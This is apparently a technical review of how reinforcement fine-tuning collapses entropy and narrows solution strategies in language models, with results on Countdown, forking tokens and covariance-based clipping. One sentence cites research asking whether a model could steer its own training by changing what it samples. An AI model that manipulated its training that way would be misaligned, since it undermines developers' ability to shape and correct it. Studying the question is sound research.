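Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raising a token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy, and increases entropy if it is below. Here that threshold is 0.45. Lowering a logit has the opposite effect, so lowering the logit of an already rare token also makes the model more certain.

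To connect this with rewards, Cui and colleagues use the average update from the bandit model, in which each logit moves by the learning rate η times p_i · A_i, where A_i is the token's advantage. This gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\text{Cov}\left(\log p,\;p\,A\right)$$

With the natural gradient, the extra factor p disappears and the covariance is between log p and A. In both versions, entropy falls if the model's more likely choices also tend to earn more reward, as they usually do in a model that already solves many of its training problems. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B and was larger for easy prompts than for hard ones. Wang, Xie and colleagues add that if every token at a position had the same advantage, the expected increases and decreases in entropy would cancel to first order.

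Sampling also makes rewards and penalties act differently. Most sampled tokens are likely ones, so rewarding them concentrates the distribution and penalising them spreads it out. Jin and colleagues tested this by training with only positive or only negative advantages. Training without penalties ended at an entropy of 0.015, slightly below the 0.018 of ordinary GRPO, while training without rewards ended at 0.88. Accuracy was 42.3% without penalties and 42.7% without rewards, compared with 45.0% when both were used.

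### Forking tokens

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy at each position in more than a million tokens of reasoning from Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics. Entropy was below 0.01 at over half of the positions, so the next token there was practically certain. It was above 0.672 at only 20% of them.

The uncertain positions typically held words such as "however", "since", "suppose" and "wait", which connect parts of the reasoning or introduce an assumption. The nearly certain ones held word endings, fragments of code and pieces of mathematical expressions. Wang, Yu and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens, because different choices there can lead to different lines of reasoning. When they varied the sampling temperature separately for the two groups, raising it at the forking tokens gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere,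 which could turn the text into nonsense.

They then trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes, computing the gradient from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The models still wrote complete answers, and the verifier scored them as usual. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 66.6% to 70.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 61.4% to 64.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model, and from 53.7% to 54.2% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter model did much worse when trained on only the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy.

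Training can do without most tokens, which is not too surprising. The policy gradient contains the factor 1 − p, so a rewarded token with a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only a hundredth of its advantage. Dropping such tokens removes little of the learning signal. The improvement in the two larger models is harder to explain. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that it comes from better exploration, since overall entropy stayed higher with 20% of the tokens than with 10%, 50% or all of them.

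Training seems to change which way the model goes at forks already present in the base model more than it creates new ones. After Wang, Yu and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter model on all tokens, 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as in the base model. Not every fork is a choice of strategy. A model can give "since" and "because" similar probabilities and continue with the same argument after either word.

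### Clip-higher, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

Entropy did not collapse in these Qwen3 runs, and at the forks it tended to rise. The runs used clip-higher, a change to GRPO's clipping rule that comes from DAPO, a 2025 variant. Clip-higher raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. One batch can then raise a rewarded token's probability from 0.01 to 0.0128 instead of 0.012.

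This acts on the updates that increase entropy, and its effect accumulates over many batches, so it matters more than its size suggests. The tokens that hit the upper limit are mostly rare ones in successful answers, and raising their probability spreads out the distribution. In the runs by Jin and colleagues, clip-higher raised entropy from 0.37 to 0.54. Loosening the lower limit instead, so that penalties could further reduce the probability of rare tokens, made the collapse slightly worse.

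Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, so its influence depends on the number of updates per batch. With the standard limits, Jin and colleagues measured a final entropy of 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. With clip-higher, more updates made entropy rise faster.

Cui and colleagues instead select tokens by their covariance. For each sampled token, they subtract the batch averages from its log probability and its advantage, then multiply the two differences. A few tokens have much larger products than the rest. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the product averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

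Clip-Cov randomly picks up to 0.02% of the batch's tokens from those with a product between 1 and 5, and removes their gradient. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the largest products, 0.2% of the batch for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter one. It keeps their gradient but adds a penalty for moving away from the probabilities at which the model sampled them, rather than from those of a fixed reference model.

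Clip-Cov probably works mainly by sparing rare tokens in failed answers from being made even less likely. Cui and colleagues describe the main threat to entropy as likely tokens with high advantages, but these can hardly produce the most extreme values when a token's advantage is multiplied by the difference between its log probability and the average. If token entropy is about 0.4, the average log probability is about −0.4. A log probability cannot exceed zero, so even a token with a probability of 1 is only 0.4 above average. Multiplying that by 2.65, the highest advantage possible in a group of eight, gives about 1.1. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a failed answer, with an advantage of −1, gives (−4.6 + 0.4) × (−1) = 4.2.

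Measurements in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) fit this calculation. In the paper's GRPO-trained models, the most extreme 1% of tokens in failed answers accounted for 83% to 92% of those answers' positive covariance, compared with about 10% for successful answers.

Both methods kept entropy up, and Cui and colleagues also reported higher accuracy. Jin and colleagues later tried the same methods on a different 7-billion-parameter model, with less clear results. The accuracies in the table are averages over seven benchmarks for Cui and colleagues and five for Jin and colleagues.

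| Update rule | Accuracy, 7B (Cui) | Accuracy, 32B (Cui) | Accuracy, 7B (Jin) | pass@64, 7B (Jin) | Final entropy, 7B (Jin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 0.018 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8% | 47.2% | 44.0% | 73.8% | 0.54 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% | 45.0% | 75.8% | 0.21 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% | 43.5% | 74.4% | 0.20 |

In Jin and colleagues' runs, none of the three methods improved accuracy on a single try, but all three raised pass@64. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Cui and colleagues, who saw their largest gains with a 32-billion-parameter model, a size that Jin and colleagues did not train.

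More general remedies did worse in the tests by Cui and colleagues. An entropy bonus had almost no effect when small and made entropy explode when large. At an intermediate strength it kept entropy stable but did not beat the other methods. An ordinary KL penalty also stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that a uniform bonus suits language poorly because it also adds randomness where only one continuation makes sense, such as in the middle of a word.

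### Two different covariances

Later tests of the covariance theory seem at first to contradict each other. Jin and colleagues recorded the covariance throughout several training runs and found that it correlated only weakly with the change in entropy from step to step. Yu and colleagues used a covariance to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between saved versions of a model, and were right in 42 of 44 cases.

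The two teams measured different quantities. Yu and colleagues measured how much the logits changed from each saved model to the next, then calculated the covariance of those changes with the log probabilities. This tests the first formula in the derivation. That formula follows from calculus and must hold for small enough changes, so the test shows that the changes between saved models were small enough. The predictions were also about the right size, with a median error of 13%.

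Jin and colleagues instead calculated the covariance between log probability and advantage, both with and without the extra factor p. This tests a further assumption, that the advantages can be used to predict how the logits will move. They suggest that this assumption fails because of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The theory assumes plain gradient steps, but language model training typically uses AdamW, which rescales each weight's step according to its recent gradients.

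The optimizer may not be the whole explanation, because the theory also assumes independent logits, as the bandit model does. Wang, Xie and colleagues also point out that the theory's covariance covers every token the model could have written at a position, while training provides an advantage only for the token it did write.

Cui and colleagues had reported that their advantage-based covariance matched the fall in entropy well. They treated each whole answer as a single choice and compared the two curves over training. Both were high at first and low later. Two curves can share that shape even if their step-to-step changes are nearly unrelated, so the match Cui and colleagues reported is compatible with the weak correlations that Jin and colleagues found.

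There is better evidence that the theory at least gets the direction of the entropy change right. When Wang, Xie and colleagues trained on successful answers using only tokens above the dividing line of e^(−H), entropy fell. When they used only tokens below it, entropy rose. With failed answers, both effects reversed. Because they changed the updates rather than just recording them, the results support a causal role for these tokens, even if the advantage-based formula predicts individual steps poorly.

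### Entropy as a guide to accuracy

If lost entropy were what limits performance, training methods that preserve more of it should generally produce better models. Yu and colleagues compared six methods on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using the same 8,000 problems. The methods were GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov, EP-GRPO (which adjusts advantages according to entropy) and GTPO (which limits the growth of entropy caused by penalties).

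The ranking by entropy did not match the ranking by accuracy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its models solved 61.0% and 71.0% of MATH500 problems, only slightly fewer than GRPO's 63.8% and 71.8%. At 3 billion parameters, Clip-Cov ended with one of the lowest entropies and the highest average accuracy over five benchmarks, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy but averaged 23.4%. At 7 billion parameters, KL-Cov had the best average, 35.7%. The Clip-Cov run at that size fell to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500 between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as its answers grew until they reached the length limit.

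Some of this disorder is probably noise. Yu and colleagues trained each model once, and a benchmark such as AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises its score by 3.3 points. At the smaller size, GRPO and KL-Cov differ by 1.1 points in average accuracy, less than the effect of two AIME problems. The experiment gives good reason to doubt a simple link between entropy and accuracy, but it can't show which method is best.

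The comparison by Jin and colleagues is less noisy because they sampled 64 answers per problem. Final entropy varied sixtyfold across their training variants, while average accuracy in mathematics stayed between 42.2% and 45.7%. A variant with an entropy of 0.017 had the second-highest accuracy. They measured entropy at the last step but chose which saved model to test for accuracy by its score on AIME 2025, so the two figures don't always come from the same step. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was +0.42 on AIME 2024, close to zero on AIME 2025, and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

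### Errors, strategies and wording

Yu and colleagues argue that total entropy is a poor guide because it adds together several kinds of variety. Their answer is reward-conditioned entropy, which separates the variety in failed answers from that in successful ones. If p₊ is the probability that an answer succeeds and h(p₊) is the uncertainty about whether it will, the entropy over complete answers is exactly

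$$H(\text{answer})=h(p_+)+(1-p_+)\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{failure})+p_+\,H(\text{answer}\mid\text{success})$$

The last term splits again, into the variety of strategies and the variety of wordings within each strategy. (Yu and colleagues also set aside answers that reach the correct result through invalid reasoning.)

A hypothetical model has 16 equally likely answers to a problem. Eight are wrong, and the other eight are correct and use two strategies, each in four wordings. The table shows how three changes would affect the model's entropy.

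| | Success or failure | Wrong answers | Strategies | Wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.69 | 2.77 |
| All errors disappear | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 2.08 |
| One strategy disappears | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0 | 0.69 | 2.43 |
| Half the wordings disappear | 0.69 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 2.43 |

The largest drop in total randomness comes from a change that is purely an improvement. Losing a whole strategy reduces the total by exactly as much as losing half the wordings, so an observer cannot tell from the total alone which loss occurred.

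Average token entropy can also be separated by whether answers failed or succeeded. Yu and colleagues found that it was higher in failed answers in all twelve trained models. The difference remained when they compared answers to the same questions, although for the two GTPO models it was within the margin of error.

So average entropy can fall just because more answers succeed. If failed answers had an entropy of 0.5 and successful ones 0.3, raising the success rate from 20% to 80% would lower the average from 0.46 to 0.34, even if neither kind of answer became less varied. This effect could explain part of the link between entropy and accuracy that Cui and colleagues found. It cannot explain a fall to near zero, which requires the successful answers to lose their randomness too.

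To measure the variety of strategies, Yu and colleagues grouped valid correct answers by their central mathematical approach and checked the grouping against human judgements. They calculated the effective number of strategies, which is e raised to the entropy over the groups. Two equally common strategies count as 2, and a 90:10 split counts as about 1.4. The table gives this number as a percentage of its value in the base model, along with pass@64 on MATH500.

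| Training method | Strategies kept, 3B | Strategies kept, 7B | pass@64, 3B | pass@64, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 94.2% | 89.6% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| DAPO | 91.1% | 88.8% | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Clip-Cov | 96.0% | 93.5% (before breakdown) | 93.2% | not reported |
| KL-Cov | 94.8% | 92.3% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| EP-GRPO | 99.9% | 96.2% | 93.2% | 94.8% |
| GTPO | 83.7% | 85.9% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Every method reduced the effective number of strategies, but by much less than one might expect from the fall in token entropy. Even GTPO, whose entropy was close to zero for most of training, kept about 85% of that number. Much of the lost randomness may therefore have been variety in wording. Yu and colleagues did not measure variety in wording directly, but Jin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.88 between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in a model's answers.

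Models that kept more strategies also tended to have a higher pass@64. Yu and colleagues treat this link as exploratory because it rests on at most six trained models at each size. At the smaller size, much of the link comes from GTPO, which is lowest on both measures. Keeping more strategies did not bring higher accuracy on a single try. At 7 billion parameters, DAPO kept fewer strategies than any method except GTPO but had the best MATH500 score, 77.2%.

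## The Countdown puzzle: the strategy is chosen in the first step

Countdown is a number puzzle. The player gets three or four numbers and has to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number exactly once. The numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 in several ways, including 4 × 7 − (9 − 5), 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 and 9 − 5 × (4 − 7).

The puzzle suits the study of strategies because a program can list every valid solution. In most mathematics problems, someone has to judge whether two correct answers use the same approach, and researchers can't see strategies that the model never writes. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown to find where in an answer a policy loses its variety. They grouped each puzzle's solutions by first number and first operation, and called each group an entrance family. Two of the solutions above belong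 to the family "4 ×" and the other to "9 −". The 150 test puzzles had 379 families, about 2.5 per puzzle.

### More correct answers, fewer solutions

Zhou and Li followed two training runs on 3-billion-parameter models. In the first, they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, using one rollout per puzzle and no KL penalty. For the second, they used public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a version already tuned to follow instructions. At each checkpoint below, they sampled 320 answers per puzzle and measured solution coverage, the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once.

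| Checkpoint | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 25 | 0.005 | 0.218 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 75 | 0.129 | 0.482 | 0.543 | 0.283 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
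| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Early in training, coverage of the possible solutions rises as the policy learns to answer in a format that the verifier can read. Fewer than 3% of the base model's answers are in that format. From step 50 to step 275, pass@1 rises from 0.051 to 0.285, while coverage falls from 0.337 to 0.111 and pass@256 falls from 0.596 to 0.385. With 320 samples per puzzle, the policy gives about 16 correct answers at step 50 and about 91 at step 275, but the later answers include only about a third as many different solutions.

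Some of the loss comes from puzzles that the policy stopped solving. It solved 91 of the 150 at least once at step 50, but only 58 of those at step 275, and no new ones. The other 33 stayed unsolved even with up to 2,048 samples each. I would be wary of this number, though, 

because at step 275 only 29% of all rollouts contain a readable answer, and on these 33 puzzles none do. The tests cut answers off at 256 tokens, whereas training had allowed 1,024, so the policy may simply have run out of room while still searching.

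The 58 puzzles solved at both steps give cleaner evidence. On these, pass@1 rose from 0.117 to 0.737 while coverage fell from 0.564 to 0.286. The GRPO tests, which allowed 1,024 tokens, showed a similar narrowing.

Two single runs are limited evidence. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested more broadly, using five random seeds, three training algorithms and five kinds of task, including Countdown. They measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem are different solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B, training lowered this chance in 14 of 15 comparisons.

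### Starting a path and completing it

To solve a puzzle through entrance family b, the policy has to start with that opening and then get the remaining arithmetic right:

$$\pi(\text{solve via }b)=\pi(\text{start with }b)\times\pi(\text{complete}\mid\text{start with }b)$$

Counting solutions doesn't show whether a policy tries a strategy less often or has become worse at completing it. Suppose a policy opens with "9 −" on 20% of its attempts and completes half of those, so that 10% of all attempts succeed this way. If training reduces that 10% to 2%, the policy may now open with "9 −" on only 4% of attempts and still complete half of them, or it may open that way as often as before but complete only a tenth.

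Zhou and Li first measured how training changed the probability of 1,530 valid solutions written by their solver. They fed each solution to the PPO checkpoints from steps 25 and 275 and compared the probability of every token. For tokens before the first operation, the log probability fell by an average of 4.50, which makes a token about 90 times less likely. For tokens after it, the average fall was 0.28, a factor of about 1.3. The first fall was 16 times larger than the second. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71, a ratio of 11.

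These ratios exaggerate the contrast because openings contain few tokens. Summed over a whole solution, the falls in log probability under PPO were 8.5 for the tokens before the first operation and 3.1 for those after it, so the opening accounts for about three-quarters of the change. The solver's text also seems to have been unlikely under the policy from the start. At step 25, the number that selects the family already had an average log probability of −8.6, whereas an even choice among four numbers would give −1.4. Some of the shift may therefore reflect the layout of the text rather than the choice of number.

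### Supplying an opening the policy didn't choose

A more direct test is to write the opening for the policy. Zhou and Li restated the puzzle, added a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *", let the policy continue, and counted how often it reached a valid solution in that family.

| Text supplied (PPO run) | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| No opening | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| First number and operation | 0.113 | 0.212 |
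| Whole first calculation | 0.102 | 0.276 |

At step 275, the opening raised completion from 0.018 to 0.212. The late GRPO checkpoint went from 0.104 to 0.188.

Some increase was inevitable, because the policy no longer had to choose the opening itself. The comparison between checkpoints is better evidence of ability. Given the same openings, the policy completed about twice as many solutions at step 275 as at step 50, so it became better at finishing paths even as it started fewer of them. Zhou and Li estimate that better completion accounts for about 66% of the change in the chance of solving a puzzle, and the shift between openings for the rest.

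The supplied opening is also a hint, since the solver picks only openings that can lead to the target. But the hint alone doesn't explain the policy's 21% success rate, because choosing at random among the possible calculations after the opening would reach the target about 7% of the time.

The best evidence that the policy could still complete solutions it had stopped using comes from 28 families that it used at least 5% of the time at step 50 and never in 320 samples at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the late policy completed 53% of attempts, compared with 48% for the early one. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the policy got worse at these solutions. It no longer chose their openings, which is what we would expect if small early leads compound.

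The result doesn't extend to every missing solution. In a larger set of 276 families that the late policy never started, many of which had never been common, the completion rate was only 8.7%. On puzzles with four numbers it was 4.9%, although random arithmetic would succeed only 1.3% of the time. Because the ability appears only when a solver supplies the opening, it is also of little use to a policy working alone.

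Reinforcement learning can also add solution types. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) removed the pattern A/B + C, and all larger patterns built from it, from a set of Countdown training puzzles. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned to use these patterns during GRPO training. The base model could write them, but it very rarely did so for puzzles they solved. A policy can therefore learn to solve more kinds of puzzle while using fewer solutions for each one.

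Park and colleagues also found that some openings are harder to complete correctly. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 77% of the time when it divided a three-number expression by a single number, but only 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. They suggest that the second form is harder because the model has to commit to the division before it has written the divisor.

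### Attempts to bring the other solutions back

If the policy can still solve puzzles from the first steps it now rarely chooses, a change that makes it choose those steps more often should recover some solutions without retraining. Zhou and Li tried several changes on 100 puzzles, with 64 samples each.

| Change to the step-275 PPO policy | pass@1 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | 0.111 |
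| Ask for a different method in the prompt | 0.282 | 0.125 |
| Force a different first operation | 0.286 | 0.104 |
| Mix in step-50 logits in the final answer only | 0.269 | 0.105 |
| Mix in step-50 logits during the reasoning | 0.277 | 0.124 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.264 | 0.127 |
| Blend layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| Draw half the samples from the step-50 policy | 0.161 | 0.211 |

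Blending layers worked best among the methods that produce a single policy. It averages the early and late weights in layers 20 to 28 and keeps the late weights in the other layers. This raised coverage by 37% with no loss of accuracy. Drawing half the samples from the early checkpoint recovered more solutions, but it lowered pass@1 because the early policy is much less accurate.

Zhou and Li count prompting as a failure and mixing logits during the reasoning as a success. The two raised coverage by almost the same amount, 0.014 and 0.013, but only prompting's margin of error includes zero. In a separate set of tests, a temperature of 2.0 with a filter that removed very unlikely tokens gave a coverage of 0.194 and a pass@1 of 0.238. That is more coverage than mixing logits gave, though these tests used 320 samples per puzzle and the higher temperature lowered accuracy somewhat.

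Both of the more successful repairs have precedents. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and found that the final model failed on 19% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench that at least one earlier checkpoint had answered correctly.

Spreading 64 samples over eight checkpoints, instead of drawing them all from the last one, raised the share of AIME 2024 competition problems solved at least once (pass@64) by more than 19 percentage points. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, averaged all the weights of an early and a late checkpoint. The blended model matched the late checkpoint's accuracy on single tries and recovered almost all of the pass@k lost during training.

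### Learning from worked solutions instead

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked solutions, can also cause this loss of variety, as Dang and colleagues observed. But Zhou and Li found that supervised training can keep far more solutions if its examples are varied. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the starting model of the GRPO run, on one to eight different solutions per puzzle from their solver.

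| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |
| Supervised, 1 solution per puzzle | 0.120 | 0.856 | 0.471 |
| Supervised, 2 solutions | 0.221 | 0.893 | 0.551 |
| Supervised, 4 solutions | 0.333 | 0.916 | 0.709 |
| Supervised, 8 solutions | 0.293 | 0.903 | 0.766 |

Supervised training on four solutions per puzzle gave more than two and a half times the coverage of the late GRPO policy, though pass@1 was lower. The solutions deliberately included different openings, so this model was trained directly on variety, unlike the GRPO model. Supervised training on only one solution per puzzle gave almost the same accuracy and coverage as GRPO at step 25. The comparison shows that a 3-billion-parameter model can be both fairly accurate and varied, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement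 learning.

Varied examples didn't prevent later narrowing either. Zhou and Li ran 500 steps of GRPO on the model trained on four solutions per puzzle. Over the last 100 updates, the entropy of its rollouts averaged only 0.085.

### Larger models and ordinary mathematics

No program can list every solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so the evidence from such problems is weaker. Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in an answer as a stand-in for the opening. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with SimpleRL, a public set of models that other researchers had made by training those base models with reinforcement learning, and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

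| Model | pass@1 | pass@64 | Entropy of the first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.063 |
| 7B, after reinforcement learning | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.744 |
| 14B, base | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.207 |
| 14B, after reinforcement learning | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.711 |

The first calculation became less varied at both model sizes. Among correct answers to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its entropy fell from 0.894 to 0.285 at 7 billion parameters and from 0.970 to 0.300 at 14 billion, so the narrowing isn't just a result of the models making fewer errors. Unlike in Countdown, it didn't come with a fall in pass@64.

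A strategy can disappear during training, as one of the word problems shows. Henry plans to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than that, drops 5 and has 110 left. The 7-billion-parameter base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct answers. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and in 53 of them it set up an equation for last year's number. But a different first calculation doesn't always mean a different strategy, since two answers can do the same steps in a different order.

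Zhou and Li also gave the trained model first calculations that the 7-billion-parameter base model had used but the trained model had not. The trained model then reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% of the time on MATH500, which has harder problems. The result of the likelihood test was in the same direction on all six benchmarks, but the change was spread over the early part of the answer, with no sudden jump at the first calculation.

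Some training sequences seem to avoid much of the narrowing. For the open model OLMo-3 7B, the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 after supervised training to 1.14 after later reinforcement learning, while pass@1 rose from 0.447 to 0.613. Its data and training differ from SimpleRL's in many ways, so the cause isn't clear.

Much stronger models also tend to repeat one solution. d'Aliberti and colleagues tested seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on the easiest three of their five difficulty levels. The models were right 99% of the time, but two correct answers to the same problem gave different solutions only 23% of the time. Without the corresponding base models, we can't tell how much of this repetition comes from reinforcement learning.

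### The very first token

A model usually writes a few words before its first calculation. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first token of the answer, typically a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". They made the model begin with each of the 20 most probable first tokens in turn, then let it write the rest as usual.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, the top-ranked first token had an average probability of 0.653, and 87.69% of the answers that began with it were correct. The 20th-ranked token had a probability of about 0.000013, but 85.41% of the answers that began with it were correct. Across nine pairs of models and datasets, the top token was roughly a thousand to ten million times as likely as the 20th, but accuracy differed by at most 6.3 percentage points.

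The link can be stronger before a model has had any such tuning. With the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy fell from 70% for the top token to 55% for the 20th, while with the instruction-tuned version it was about 97% for both.

Early reasoning can be important even if the link at the first token is weak. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that when a model's first reasoning step is wrong, its final answer usually is too. A model that starts with "Let" or "First" can still choose a good step, but some opening moves in Countdown make the puzzle impossible to solve.

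GRPO nevertheless made the most likely first token even more likely during training. The most common first token appears in the largest number of successful rollouts, and GRPO assigns it their advantage however little it contributed to their success.

Kim and No's remedy, REFT, changes how training rollouts begin. For each prompt, it picks four of the model's 20 most likely first tokens at random, with equal chances, and divides the rollouts evenly among them, so in a group of eight, each token starts two. The model generates the remaining tokens as usual, and the scoring and update rule stay the same. Raising the temperature would be a poor substitute because even at 2.0, a group of eight would include the 20th-ranked token only about 1.4% of the time, and the extra randomness would also affect the rest of the reasoning.

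The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, including versions that moved the same procedure to a later position.

| Training rollouts | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 84.53% | 95.38% | 98.64% |
| REFT at the first token | 86.28% | 96.13% | 99.39% |
| Same procedure at the second token | 85.29% | 95.60% | 98.48% |
| Same procedure at the most uncertain of the first 64 tokens | 85.37% | 95.45% | 97.95% |
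| Temperature 2.0 at the first token only | 85.59% | 95.83% | 98.56% |

The gains are small here because the model already solves most of the problems. On four harder benchmarks, REFT raised average pass@1 by 3.1 to 5.1 percentage points for three models, each trained with three random seeds. REFT also did better than branching at the most uncertain position, as the work on forking tokens would suggest doing.

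Kim and No tested whether REFT helps only because it stops training from favouring common opening words. When they ran ordinary GRPO but left the first token out of the update, pass@1 hardly changed, at 84.61%. When they did the same with REFT's rollouts, it was 85.75%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the model learns from the rest of those rollouts. They also found that answers with different first tokens differed more in their later text, but they measured only overall similarity of meaning, so it is unclear how often a new opening word led to a new strategy.

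## Behaviours the model rarely or never produces

By the end of its Countdown training, the policy could still finish solutions that it no longer started. A behaviour that the base model almost never produced is a harder case. The verifier can reward the behaviour only if it appears in a rollout, so the outcome of training should depend on how rare the behaviour is at the start.

### A film quotation learned from different starting points

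Clay and colleagues measured this with a task that a program can check exactly. The model had to produce the line "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". They used three versions of each of four Qwen models. The first was unmodified. They fine-tuned the second on film quotations, a fifth of which were the target line, to raise the line's prior probability. They trained the third away from the line until it no longer appeared in 10,000 samples.

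All of them then went through reinforcement learning with a sparse reward. A rollout containing the line received between 0.5 and 1, depending on how much extra text it included, and any other rollout received 0. The table shows the probability of the line before and after training.

| Model | Prior raised | Unmodified | Prior suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
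| Qwen2-7B | 28.75% → 99.6% | 3.52% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04% → 98.7% | 0.48% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96% → 92.5% | 0.31% → 0.71% | 0% → 0% |

If rollouts are sampled in groups of eight, a behaviour with a 3.52% chance of appearing in each rollout appears in about a quarter of the groups, and one with a 0.48% chance appears in fewer than 4%. Even the unmodified Qwen2-7B made little progress for about 40 steps before its reward rose sharply.

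The 3.52% and 0.48% priors come from different models, so the prior may not be the only reason their results differ so much. Comparing versions of one model is safer. Qwen3-1.7B reached 98.7% from a prior of 14% but only 10% from 0.48%. Clay and colleagues count the second run as a failure, although the probability rose twentyfold. In the bandit model, rare strategies start slowly and then speed up, so a longer run might have succeeded.

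Clay and colleagues connect these results to the coverage principle, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025. The principle holds that pretraining prepares a model for later training mainly by giving good answers a non-negligible probability. A model can predict text well on average and still lack this coverage for a particular task. Because training depends on what a model samples, Jang, Falck and colleagues asked in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) whether a model could influence its own training by changing what it samples.

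Clay and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with a graded one:

$$r=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{D}{n}\right)$$

D is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the answer into the quotation, and n is the length of the longer of the two. The quotation has 68 characters. An answer that stops after "chocolates" is 36 characters short and earns 0.47, so better attempts can still earn more than worse ones in a group with no exact match.

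With this reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7% instead of 0.71%. The models that started at 0% stayed there. One possible reason is that the reward gives them little to learn from, since an answer ten times as long as the quotation can earn at most 0.1, whatever it contains.

Partial credit can also work less well than a sparse reward. With a raised prior, Qwen3-8B reached 100% under both rewards, but Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact line less often with the graded reward than with the sparse one. A single wrong letter lowers the graded reward by only 1/68, or about 0.015. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04, the formula for the best policy multiplies the odds of the exact line over a version with one wrong letter by just 1.4, compared with about 70 billion under a reward of 1 or 0.

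### Partial credit on one competition problem

The second experiment used a problem from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The task is to count the pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51. Both counts include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

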